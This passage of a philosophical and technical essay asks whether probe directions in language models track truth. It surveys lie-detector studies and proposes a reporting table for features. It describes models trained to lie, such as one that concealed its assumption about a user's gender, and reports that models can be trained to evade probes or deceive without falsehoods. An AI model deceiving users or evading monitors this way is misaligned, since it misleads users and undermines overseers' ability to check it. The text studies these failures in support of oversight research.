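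In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish a weak hope from a strong one for what lie detectors can contribute to safety. The weak hope is that detectors will be useful alongside other methods, even if they respond to something that merely accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that they will support claims such as "there is at least a 95 per cent chance that this model does not believe it has a certain goal". A loose "lying" label may not matter much for the weak hope, but the strong hope requires the direction to track the model's belief in the unusual cases where that belief differs both from what the model says and from what it has been told to say.

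Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on models instructed to lie and on models trained to lie. Some of the trained models, for example, assumed that the user was a woman but denied having any idea of the user's gender. The researchers checked the hidden belief by reading the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The three detectors that did not read this reasoning were 81 to 85 per cent accurate on instructed lies but 50 to 65 per cent accurate on trained ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for now. They also point out that showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so they could test detectors only on lies that someone could detect in another way.

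### Whether experiments can choose the label

Egan allows that a gloss can be wrong, so a deflationist can accept all these results. People want to label a direction in terms of truth so that they can catch a model stating falsehoods, but that purpose doesn't make the direction behave as the label predicts. For example, the probes that ranked "[11]" above "(13)" failed even though their purpose was good.

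A realist will reply that this makes the choice of label an empirical question. If two labels predict different activations, we can test which is right. Researchers can keep designing cases that separate truth from whatever usually accompanies it. If only one label keeps predicting the activations correctly, the realist will say that it gives the direction's content, regardless of what anyone wanted to know.

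The deflationist can reasonably reply that a label predicts activations only if we add a view about how often the direction goes wrong. Suppose a probe gives high scores to 90 out of 100 popular misconceptions. We would expect this if the label were "follows from what people commonly assert". We would also expect it if the label were "true" and we added that the direction usually goes wrong where many people do. With that addition, both labels fit all 100 results, but the errors are the 90 high scores if the label is "true" and the 10 low ones if it is "follows from what people commonly assert". Cummins met the same difficulty with the machine that can be described as playing chess badly or "schess" perfectly.

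The realist can look for further evidence about the 90. We could give the model a passage with good evidence that people use all of their brains, but nothing about what people say. Separately, we could give it a passage reporting that people have stopped repeating the ten per cent claim, but nothing about whether it is true. If the evidence lowered the score and the report didn't, it would be unreasonable to insist that the direction was about what people assert. Such tests are feasible, because Poulis and colleagues mention earlier research in which adding a premise before a statement changed a probe's score for it.

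However, evidence reaches a language model only through its inputs and training data, so a direction that passed this test could still represent what all that material supports rather than what is true. The two differ only when the material is misleading, as it would be if Poland moved its capital and nobody recorded it. No experiment on the model could then settle which label to use. The deflationist will say that the choice depends on our purposes. A traveller who wants to know the capital will count a high score for Warsaw as an error, while an engineer who wants to know whether the model made good use of its sources won't.

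The realist can answer that people are in the same position. If all of someone's evidence is misleading, we say that they have a false belief about the world, not a true belief about their evidence. We should say the same about a model if it revises the state in response to evidence and the state guides its behaviour, as a belief would. The experiments on retraction give this comparison some support, but they concern one kind of behaviour in fairly small models. Experiments can therefore settle much more of the choice than talk of purposes suggests, including the choice between truth and obedience, but they can't settle by themselves whether the content concerns only the text or also the world.

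### What a careful report of a feature would state

Joshi and colleagues set out which claims different kinds of evidence support, using a model's refusals of harmful requests as an example. If researchers can predict refusals from the activations at some layer, they can claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can claim this effect for the prompts they tested, but not that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Barez and colleagues report similar calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims about features.

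A label of a word or two is too short to include this information, so a report needs to give it separately. The table does this for the direction that Marks and Tegmark found in the 13-billion-parameter model by training on statements about cities and their negations.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Activating inputs | High scores for true statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary, plain or negated. Read at layer 15, from the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. |
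| Effects of intervention | Adding the direction to false translations moved the model's answers 85 per cent of the way to those for true ones. Subtracting it from true translations moved them 97 per cent of the way back. |
| Known divergences | Follows truth where truth and probable wording conflict. No results for popular misconceptions or little-known facts. A similar probe in a later model preferred false answers that obeyed an instruction. |
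| Purpose of the label | To study whether one direction separates true from false across subjects. No evidence that it can detect lies. |

The report should state the purpose because it determines which divergences matter. Someone monitoring a model for deception has to consider what happens when the model has a motive to mislead, while someone studying how models store facts can ignore this. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can train a model to evade a probe. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models can reliably deceive without saying anything false, so even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Such a probe would also give a low score to an honest mistake.
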